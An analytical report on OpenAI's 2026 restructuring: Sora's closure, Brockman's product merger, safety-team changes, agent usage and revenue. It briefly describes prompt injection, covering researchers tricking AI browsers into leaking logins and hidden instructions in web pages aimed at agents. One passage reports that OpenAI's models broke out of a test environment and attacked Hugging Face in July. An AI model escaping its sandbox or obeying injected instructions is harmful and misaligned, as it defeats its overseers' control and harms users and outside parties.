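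Legal risk was part of the case against the adult mode, but OpenAI accepted considerable legal risk in other projects. Researchers had tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' login details. OpenAI responded to the wider problems of a separate browser by adding to its main product agents that can log into websites. It also continued with the device after Apple sued, even though a speaker that may record people at home also brings privacy risks.

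Overlap with ChatGPT and Codex best predicts which projects OpenAI absorbed. Atlas, Pulse and Prism all did things a general assistant could do, so OpenAI could close the separate products and keep most of their functions. Overlap doesn't predict what happened to the adult mode, which was always going to be part of ChatGPT, or to video, which OpenAI had also planned to add to it.

A two-part rule fits the decisions better than any of these alone. OpenAI absorbed a project if it helped ChatGPT or Codex do useful work, and dropped or paused it if it didn't and was also expensive or risky. That covers nearly everything in the table, partly because "useful work" is so vague. The rule also makes the decisions look more coordinated than they were. OpenAI had begun its retreat from checkout before Fidji Simo's speech about "side quests", and the adult mode had been in trouble since at least December.

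The device doesn't fit even this looser rule. A need for its own route to customers wouldn't explain why OpenAI kept the device, because Atlas already provided one. OpenAI may have thought Chrome was too well established to beat, while nobody yet dominates the market for AI devices. Altman's personal commitment to the project with Ive could be another reason. Neither reason has much to do with focusing on coding and business customers.

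## April and May 2026: Greg Brockman takes charge of all products

OpenAI made most of these cuts before it settled who would run its products. Fidji Simo, who had ordered staff in March to narrow the product range, went on medical leave on 3 April and never returned to the job. Greg Brockman stood in for her until 15 May, when he took over permanently and put the head of Codex in charge of ChatGPT as well.

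### Simo's medical leave

Simo had a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that makes the heart race when a person stands up. She told employees that she had put off tests and treatments since joining the company and had "pushed a little too far", according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). She expected to be away for several weeks. Her title by then was chief executive of AGI (artificial general intelligence) deployment. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

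In her place, Brockman took over the product organization, while Sarah Friar, the strategy chief Jason Kwon and the revenue chief Denise Dresser shared the business side. Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects under Sam Altman, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms. These firms own many companies, so a deal with one can bring an AI developer many customers at once. Dresser took on most of Lightcap's old work. Kate Rouch, the marketing chief, stepped down at the same time to recover from cancer.

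OpenAI replaced or moved much of its business management within weeks of telling staff to win more business customers. The timing was bad, but two of the changes were due to illness, and the April memo contains no sign of a plan to give Brockman lasting control.

### The memo of 15 May

WIRED obtained the memo that made Brockman's role permanent. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* quotes him as writing that OpenAI wanted to "execute with maximum focus toward the agentic future" and win with both consumers and businesses. He planned to "invest in a single agentic platform", meaning one built around agents, and to merge ChatGPT and Codex into one product. The Verge also saw the memo. AIChief's *OpenAI Reshuffles Leaders to Conquer AI Agent Race*, which retells The Verge's report, quotes another of the memo's aims, to "bring agents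 to ChatGPT scale".

Brockman kept the data centers and divided the product organization among four people:

- Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, took over the core product and platform for consumers, businesses and developers.
- Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, moved to products for businesses and critical industries.
- Ashley Alexander, a former Instagram vice president who had been running OpenAI's health products, took over consumer products.
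- Vijaye Raji took over infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth. "Infrastructure" here presumably means the software underneath the products, since Brockman kept the data centers.

The choice of Sottiaux shows that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to become more like Codex. Codex had a little over 5 million weekly users in early June, according to a Financial Times report that Goria (2026) summarized for Fortune. That was less than 1% of ChatGPT's audience, yet Sottiaux, who led Codex, now ran the core of both products. Turley had run ChatGPT while it grew to more than 900 million weekly users, and Brockman moved him to business customers.

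OpenAI said that Simo had worked on the changes with Brockman and would return, but it gave no date. It is unclear what job she would have returned to, since Brockman was now permanently in charge of her products and other executives had been running the business side since April. Simo stepped down eight weeks later and stayed on as an adviser.

### What one product team changes

Until May, ChatGPT, Codex and the API had separate teams, which The Next Web says competed for compute, engineers and management's attention. The three products now share one roadmap. Sottiaux decides when to build a feature, such as an agent that fills in forms on websites, and one group builds it for all three.

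The disadvantage is that requests from all customers then go into the same queue. A bank may want records of every action an agent takes, while a student may want faster answers. Turley and Alexander can each argue for their customers, but both seem to depend on Sottiaux's engineers for the underlying product.

The merger also let one group of managers directly compare the products' chip needs. They all reported to the executive who ran the data centers, whereas at the start of the year Simo and Brockman would have had to negotiate. The merger added no chips, so free users' questions and paying programmers' tasks still competed for the same capacity. Research remained separate under Mark Chen, so OpenAI's largest allocation decision, how to divide compute between research and customers, was about as hard as before.

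In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz published at the beginning of April, Brockman called the super app the tip of an iceberg. "It's about the harness," he said, explaining that the more important work was to unify the technology below the app, a change customers would not see.

A harness is the software that lets a model act. The model can't open a file by itself, for example. When a user asks for a folder of invoices to be turned into a spreadsheet, the harness sends the model the request and a list of available files and tools. The model outputs an instruction to open the first invoice. The harness checks that the user has allowed this, opens the file and sends the contents back. The model then outputs the next instruction, and the process repeats until the spreadsheet is finished.

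OpenAI was combining several slightly different harnesses. Brockman described the Codex app as a general harness plus an agent that can program, which explains why OpenAI built the super app outward from Codex. The same harness could work with spreadsheets and documents, and OpenAI would need to add only a small plug-in for finance or law.

A shared harness also concentrates risk. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page in the hope that an agent will obey them, a trick called prompt injection. A hole in the shared harness that allows this exposes ChatGPT, Codex and API customers at once, although OpenAI can also protect them all with a single fix.

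Brockman admitted that Codex was still hard to use for people who don't program, because they ran into setup errors that a developer would know how to fix. He said OpenAI had already done "the super hard part" by building a capable AI, and that making it widely usable was much easier. That seems too optimistic, since in the same interview he blamed OpenAI's late start against Anthropic on neglecting this kind of practical usability.

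The new structure also depended heavily on Brockman. He had spent most of the previous 18 months on chips and training systems, so he had a good idea of what the next models could do but little recent practice running consumer products. He was also a central figure in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a court had dismissed by the time EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences* described the reorganization.

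### Brockman's argument about compute

Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for people. He said the company would not have enough chips even for those. Creative expression and entertainment ranked lower.

OpenAI kept its image generator even though, like Sora, it takes a lot of chips and many people use it for fun. Brockman said this was because the image generator is built on the same architecture as OpenAI's GPT language models, whereas Sora is on "a different branch of the tech tree". When OpenAI improves the GPT models or the software for training them, some of the benefit carries over to images, speech and code, but much less carries over to a video model built differently. To stay competitive in video, OpenAI would have had to pay for a second line of models with its own training runs and specialists.

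This is the best explanation OpenAI has given for closing Sora. It explains why image generation survived, and it is consistent with the canceled training run for a new video model. But Brockman gave no figures, and he was speaking a week after the announcement, when he had reason to defend the decision.

OpenAI would also still have to maintain two kinds of model, because it was continuing the Sora research for robotics, which Brockman called "still a little bit in the research phase".

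When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting on text models, Brockman said "absolutely, yes", but argued that a company has to choose. "The sum of random vectors is zero," he said, meaning that teams pushing in different directions cancel each other out. The comparison works for engineers building three versions of the same feature, but less well for experiments with new products, because most of those can fail as long as one succeeds. Benedict Evans made this argument for OpenAI's wider range of projects in 2025.

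Brockman was confident in the choice because of what he expected from text models. He said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far they could go, and that they would lead to AGI. He described a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time, then got a solution from OpenAI's model in 12 hours. That example doesn't show whether language models will understand physical scenes as well as models trained on video. If they don't, OpenAI will have given an advantage to Google and other companies that kept selling video.

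### Google's audience and Anthropic's customers

Brockman rejected the idea that OpenAI was abandoning consumers for business customers. He compared the super app to a laptop, which people use for both personal tasks and work. OpenAI needed both groups, since consumers still brought in most of its revenue. Its 2 million business customers brought in about 40%, a share that could reach half by the end of the year, according to the Financial Times report that Goria summarized.

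Google threatened that consumer income because it could put Gemini into products people already used. OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT more useful than a chatbot, so that people would have a reason to open it even with Gemini in their search engine or inbox. Google was working on the same idea, and coding agents were near the top of the program at its developer conference, which opened days after the memo. OpenAI had released GPT-4o the day before the 2024 conference. This time, as The Next Web pointed out, it was responding "with an org chart", which gave users nothing to try.

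To compete with Anthropic, OpenAI planned to sell Codex's abilities to people who don't write code and have Turley build products for large companies. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had fallen behind because its models did very well in programming competitions but had never been exposed to the messy code that real companies work with. OpenAI put a team on the problem in mid-2025, and by April Brockman thought that the company had caught up and that people tended to prefer its product in direct comparisons. Even if he was right about the product, businesses in Ramp's data were moving to Anthropic that same month.

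Another competitor, the AI code editor Cursor, had reached $2 billion in annualized revenue, about twice what Codex was making early in the year.

Consumers and office workers may want different things from an AI system, which would make it harder to compete with both rivals using one product. Many ChatGPT users complained in 2025 that GPT-5 was too cold, but that would matter little to someone who wants a bug fixed. If Sottiaux's team builds mainly for work, Alexander may have trouble keeping the people who come to ChatGPT to talk.

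By August, Brockman's influence went well beyond products. He was meeting more customers and assembling a leadership team that he hoped would help OpenAI overtake Anthropic among businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Lightcap announced his departure that month. Dresser left too, and Dali Rajic, who had been president of the security company Wiz, replaced her. One person told Axios that insiders thought the removal of underperforming leaders was overdue.

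The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 had a different explanation. In July, its article *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counted at least 11 senior departures since April and attributed them to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on business and cut exploratory projects. That explanation fits Bill Peebles and Kevin Weil, whose projects OpenAI had closed or split up, but not Simo, who had promoted the narrower focus herself and left because of illness.

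Brockman was still setting priorities in December. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo in which he told staff to judge projects by "time-discounted revenue", which counts money for less the later it arrives. At an illustrative rate of 50% a year, $100 million due in two years is worth about $44 million today ($100 million divided by 1.5 squared). He also told teams to plan for six months instead of two years, and called weekly users a "proxy metric" that takes a further step to turn into revenue. This was a change from May, when the aim had been to bring agents to as many people as used ChatGPT. OpenAI would still make some long-term bets, such as drug development, but a new project like the original Sora would have trouble passing Brockman's test.

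### Sora closed before the reorganization

Some accounts of the May memo make Sora's closure look like part of it. The summary at the top of The Next Web's article says in one sentence that OpenAI is merging its products and "killing side projects", although the article itself lists Sora among the things OpenAI had already shut. Goria wrote in June that OpenAI had sidelined its video product "to focus on the reorganization", which could easily make readers mistakenly think the reorganization came first.

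The published passages of the memo discuss ChatGPT, Codex and agents, but not Sora. Sora's closure clearly came before the memo. Altman told staff about it on 24 March, and Axios reported it that day. A week later, Kantrowitz opened his interview by asking why OpenAI had shut down video generation. Altman and Brockman appeared on a podcast on 21 April, and the episode description in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026) includes "Why Sora got cut". OpenAI says the app and website closed on 26 April, 19 days before the memo.

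By 15 May, OpenAI had already closed the Sora app. Only the Sora API was still running, and OpenAI had scheduled it to close in September.

Altman announced Sora's closure while Simo was still head of products, so it was not Brockman's first act as her permanent replacement. It is still reasonable to connect the closure with the merger, since both followed from the decision to concentrate on agents.

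### Who oversees safety and security

In his 24 March message to staff about Sora and Spud, Altman also said he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on supply chains, data centers and raising capital, The Information reported. Mark Chen took over safety, which covers work to stop models from causing harm. Brockman took over security, which protects OpenAI's models and systems from theft and attack.

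In July OpenAI merged safety further into research. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. If Glaese reported to Chen, as her title suggests, two executives now separated the safety teams from Altman, who had overseen them directly until March.

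Chen argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A team that examines a finished model can ask for a delay, but by then OpenAI has paid for the training and probably planned the release. Safety researchers who join earlier can change how the model learns.

Critics worry about the safety team's independence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. A safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product, because its managers are also responsible for producing better models. Chen's argument doesn't really address this concern, because OpenAI could involve safety staff from the beginning and still let someone outside research stop a launch.

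OpenAI's record makes the criticism more persuasive. In 2023 it promised 20% of its compute to Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI smarter than people, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, before any of the changes to Sora or to Simo's job.

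Another dispute followed in August over the Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and split its work among existing teams. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, and that the people leading work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle the different risks, but disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain at least has a view of all the work.

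In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brockman had been responsible for security since March, as well as for products and data centers. That was a lot to give one executive, but there is no evidence that his workload contributed to the attack. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he and his interviewer debated whether OpenAI had taken security seriously enough before the attack.

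None of the reporting shows that the product cuts caused the changes in safety oversight. 智东西 comes closest, blaming the new priorities for Heidecke's departure, among others, but it offers no evidence specific to him. eWeek discusses the product consolidation and the safety failures together without saying that one led to the other. Constantin says OpenAI described the Preparedness changes as streamlining before a stock-market listing, which is a different motive. The best evidence of a connection is Altman's explanation in March that he handed over safety and security partly to spend more time getting data centers built. The shortage of computing capacity was also the main reason for closing Sora.

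## June to December 2026: the merged product, the end of the Sora API and talks on licensing Sora

OpenAI released the merged ChatGPT and Codex product on 9 July, eight weeks after Greg Brockman's memo. Over the next few months, the number of people using OpenAI's agents and the company's revenue from business customers rose sharply, but its losses also grew. Sora's last public service was due to close in September, and by October OpenAI was discussing a plan to let a startup revive the model.

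### The release of 9 July

The release was roughly on schedule. In early June OpenAI had said it would combine Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas in one desktop app within weeks, according to *OpenAI to roll Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into desktop superapp within weeks* (Chang, 2026). *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (Goria, 2026) summarized a Financial Times report of a broader plan, in which OpenAI would also redesign its website and phone app, adding coding tools, image generation and apps from partners such as Canva and Booking.com.

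The new desktop app had three parts: Chat for conversation, Codex for programming, and ChatGPT Work for other office tasks. OpenAI made all three available on Mac and Windows with every plan, including the free one. On the web and on phones, ChatGPT Work went first to Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers, with Plus and Business to follow within days. Linux users got a preview of the desktop app in August, according to *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT, Work, and Codex to Linux in Desktop Preview* (Lojo, 2026).

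A finance employee might ask ChatGPT Work why last month's spending differed from the budget. The agent breaks the job into steps, gathers figures from connected apps and local files, and produces a spreadsheet or a set of slides. It can work for hours, and longer jobs use more of the subscriber's allowance. Users can require it to ask before taking important actions. OpenAI also has another model review some of those actions first, which partly protects against the hidden-instruction attacks that a shared harness makes more dangerous.

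Early reviews of the desktop app were bad. OpenAI had built it from the Codex app and renamed the old ChatGPT app ChatGPT Classic, so people who only wanted to chat had to look for the chat function inside a tool designed for programmers. Tsai (2026) collected the reactions in *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic*. Benedict Evans called the app "a total mess" and asked how a project, a task and a chat differed. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith predicted that the app would drive away casual users. John Gruber thought the confusing design reflected a disorganized company.

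In May OpenAI had put one team in charge of all three products, partly to prevent this sort of confusion. The merged app was confusing anyway, perhaps partly because the team started from a coding tool and had only eight weeks. On 17 July OpenAI made chat prominent again. The writer M.G. Siegler credited the company with correcting the mistake quickly, while Gruber complained that the app still lacked sync. Most of these critics were writing about the Mac version, and the phone app kept its simpler design.

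### How many people used the agents

OpenAI published frequent user counts for Codex, and in July it began including ChatGPT Work in them. The earlier figures, for Codex alone, come from 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), TechRadar's *A new rhythm for collaboration is emerging* and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The combined figures come from 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) and 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

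| Date in 2026 | Users | Products counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | about 600,000 | Codex | 虎嗅网 |
| Mid-May | 4 million | Codex | TechRadar |
| 2 June | more than 5 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| 16 July | more than 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 凤凰网 |
| 21 August | 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 虎嗅网 |
| 29 September | more than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 新浪网 |

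The July figures are hard to interpret. 凤凰网 pointed out that OpenAI did not say whether "active" meant daily or weekly, or what a person had to do to count as a user. Some of the new users were ChatGPT customers trying a new button. The head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, described the August total as Codex users, but internal data obtained by CNBC showed about the same number for OpenAI's coding and work agents together. The figures therefore do not show that seven times as many people used Codex in September as in June.

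The best evidence on Codex alone covers the months before the merger. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside software development. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. The researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and its finance chief was one of the paper's reviewers, but the researchers had access to usage records that nobody outside the company has.

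Brockman had set out in May to bring agents to ChatGPT's scale. By late September, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in May. OpenAI had reorganized around agents, but their 35 million users were still only about 3% of ChatGPT's total. That was rapid progress from June, when Codex users had been about half a percent.

Google was growing too. Tsai quotes a July estimate of about 1.1 billion active users for ChatGPT, 900 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, though it doesn't include the period over which users were counted. Gemini had 650 million monthly users the previous October. By Similarweb's count, ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites kept falling, to around 53%. ChatGPT was gaining users but losing share, much as it had been before the cuts.

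### Revenue, losses and the delayed listing

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up almost 50% from the second and nearly triple that of a year earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the increase to demand for newer models and business products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also credited steep price cuts and the emphasis on agents.

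Most of the increase came from businesses. Brockman said in early November that business revenue had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of the total, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). This fits the earlier figures. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, and business customers brought in about 40% of revenue in June, which would be $2.7 billion for the quarter. Doubling that gives $5.4 billion, or 54% of the $10 billion total. By this rough calculation, business customers accounted for about four-fifths of the increase, and other revenue grew by only about 15%.

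金融界 cites The Information's report that demand for image models had also raised API revenue. OpenAI had kept image generation when it dropped video, so at least one creative product could earn money from developers.

Advertising was still a small business for OpenAI, which said in August that it was on course to earn $1 billion a year from ads (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That is about $250 million a quarter, or 2.5% of third-quarter revenue.

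OpenAI's costs grew even more than its revenue:

| Measure | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss excludes employees' stock pay, which was another $2.6 billion in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) notes that the dollar figure for the adjusted loss is based on profit margins in the Wall Street Journal. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, quotes the Journal's conclusion that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

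Closing Sora could do little to reduce losses this large. At the reported $1 million a day, Sora would have lost about $90 million a quarter, less than 1% of the third-quarter loss. If offering fewer products improved OpenAI's finances, it did so mainly by helping the company earn more elsewhere.

OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic but had not overtaken it. Its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion was less than Anthropic's $11.6 billion in the second quarter. At the end of July, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was just over $40 billion, according to 虎嗅网. Anthropic's growth was slowing, though. The tracking firm TickerTrends found that Claude Code had grown 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8% for Codex.

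Annualized revenue figures need to be read with care. In October, OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore says was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The lower figure is more plausible. Revenue averaged $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter, and a fast-growing company could have reached the $4.2 billion a month needed for $50 billion a year by October. The earlier figure of $70 billion would have required $5.8 billion a month.

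Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that by November OpenAI was preparing for a possible listing in early 2027. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI was also raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in its March funding round. Anthropic was aiming to go public at $1.4 trillion. On 1 December, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders have to rely on leaks and executives' remarks for most of its figures, and they can't see what individual products earned or cost.

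### New models, extra usage and more chips

OpenAI grew after the cuts, but that doesn't show that the cuts caused the growth. Codex was growing quickly before OpenAI closed anything. 虎嗅网 credits the turnaround to two February releases, a stronger coding model called GPT-5.3 Codex and the desktop app. Codex's weekly users more than tripled in about ten weeks, from about 600,000 at the start of the year to 2 million by mid-March. Over the next eleven weeks, which included the closure of Sora, they grew two and a half times to 5 million, a larger increase in users but a slightly lower growth rate.

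OpenAI also kept releasing new versions in the second period. In April it let Codex operate other programs on a user's computer and released another model, GPT-5.5. It then added tools for particular office jobs and offered some free usage. Any of these changes could have brought in users whether or not Sora was still running.

The July surge has even more possible causes. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, ChatGPT Work and the merged app on the same day. According to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, traffic was about twice its previous peak within 48 hours. OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour usage limits on Plus, Business and Pro plans when it reached 6 million users, and renewed everyone's allowance as the total rose. 凤凰网 compared this to a sales promotion that gives away computing power.

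OpenAI was short of chips, but it had moved capacity to Codex to win customers from Anthropic, and giving away so much usage served the same aim. Hours after OpenAI announced 7 million users, Anthropic, apparently in response, extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. These promotions make the summer user counts a poor guide to how many people would pay the normal price.

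The chips probably came mostly from new data centers. OpenAI had roughly tripled its computing budget for 2026, while closing Sora freed only a small share of its chips. OpenAI also made its software more efficient in July, which gave each subscriber about 10% more capacity and may have mattered more than Sora's chips.

The cuts could still have helped through the new models. OpenAI moved some of Sora's chips to Spud and canceled the training of a new video model, and either decision might have let it finish a language model sooner or train it better. Its managers also had fewer products to oversee. Outsiders can't measure these effects because OpenAI hasn't published how it divided its chips and staff. The timing of the revenue growth doesn't show whether the cuts helped, either. The Information described the strong third quarter as a recovery from a slower period. It was the first full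 quarter after the Sora app closed, which is consistent with the cuts having helped, but OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 and the merged app that quarter.

OpenAI would very likely have gained many Codex users in 2026 even if it had kept Sora, because demand for coding agents was rising so fast. Anthropic is a partial comparison. It had no video app to close, and Claude Code's annualized revenue grew from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June.

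### The end of the Sora API

The Sora API reached its announced closing date, 24 September, five months after the app closed. OpenAI offered no replacement, so developers whose software generated video with Sora had to switch to another company's model. They also had to retest their prompts, because two video models can produce quite different clips from the same description.

Developers could still turn to other suppliers, including several whose models already ranked above Sora 2 Pro. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October that Google and xAI had continued to work on video while OpenAI stayed out. OpenAI's departure doesn't seem to have persuaded its main competitors that video was a mistake.

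### Talks with the Katzenberg startup

Investors were still interested in video too. In September, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles were starting a company to train video models for filmmakers. They were talking to potential investors, reportedly including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The third founder, former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa, had earlier started the investment firm WndrCo with Katzenberg.

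A month later, The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to let this startup take over Sora, adapt it and sell software or services based on it. OpenAI would receive a stake of unspecified size in the company. 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) gives a detailed account of the report but wrongly says OpenAI abandoned Sora in May.

The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get Sora's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A company that has the weights can run the model on its own chips and retrain it on material such as a studio's footage. AI developers guard weights because they can't reliably take them back once another company has a copy. Peebles already knew how Sora worked and had been trained, so giving his company the weights would reveal less than giving them to a stranger. 凤凰网 says the startup would have deep enough access to customize the model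 heavily, with or without the weights.

Whether OpenAI hands over the weights also matters because of the chip shortage. If OpenAI kept the weights and ran Sora for the startup, it would again be using its own chips to generate video. If it handed them over, the startup would have to find and pay for the chips, and OpenAI could still profit if the business succeeded. Handing over the weights would therefore fit well with OpenAI's stated reason for closing Sora.

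It is less obvious how much the startup would gain. Sora had fallen behind its rivals by March, and OpenAI had canceled its successor. Still, customizing Sora would be quicker than training a first model from scratch, and filmmakers may care more about controlling a shot than about a model's general ranking. They may also trust Katzenberg more than OpenAI, which has had copyright disputes with the studios.

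Neither company had commented publicly by mid-October, and Shao's November article still listed Sora among the projects that OpenAI had dropped.

The same October report suggested that OpenAI was adding side projects again. The company had hired a co-founder of Patreon, a site where fans pay artists and writers, to run a new division for "creator products", and it was still working on robotics and its costly hardware device. A month later, OpenAI no longer had a separate robotics team.

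### The robotics team

In March, OpenAI had said that Sora's researchers would work on world simulation to advance robotics. On 13 November, Shao reported that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team. The team's researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen, and its applied robotics and hardware staff joined the product organization under Brockman. The change was so recent that OpenAI still had a booth reserved at a robotics conference in Austin that week, but Shao found it empty.

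OpenAI told Shao that at the start of the year its researchers had assumed the best approach to robotics was to build on models such as Sora. The company said general models, including GPT-6 Astra, had since proved directly usable for robots, so it wanted robotics researchers to work with the people building those models.

Guanya Shi, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had heard about the change before Shao asked him. He read it as a sign that OpenAI considered robotics "no longer a special problem". On this view, a company can adapt a general model to robots much as it would to programming or legal work.

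If OpenAI's account is right, its March statement was sincere but soon out of date. The new approach also supports Brockman's decision to bet on the GPT models instead of maintaining a second line based on video. But the evidence so far is limited. Researchers who connected GPT-6 Astra to robots found that it did surprisingly well on some tasks, which doesn't show that it can do everything a model trained on video could. Shao says that OpenAI no longer sees Sora as the most promising starting point for robots, but doesn't say whether the company has stopped its world simulation research.

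OpenAI denied that it was retreating from robotics. A spokesperson said that robots remained a core part of its long-term vision and that the reorganization would speed up the work. OpenAI is still developing a humanoid robot, which Sam Altman hopes to demonstrate publicly in 2027. The company also kept the researchers and found new places for them, which it would have had less reason to do if it were giving up on robotics.

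There are reasons to be cautious about that assurance. OpenAI closed an earlier robotics team in 2020 and did not rebuild one until 2024. In April it also said it remained committed to scientific research while spreading the OpenAI for Science staff among other teams. Robotics researchers now have to compete for chips inside a much larger group, and their products may take years to earn anything. The demonstration planned for 2027 will be a better test of OpenAI's commitment than the researchers' place in the organization.
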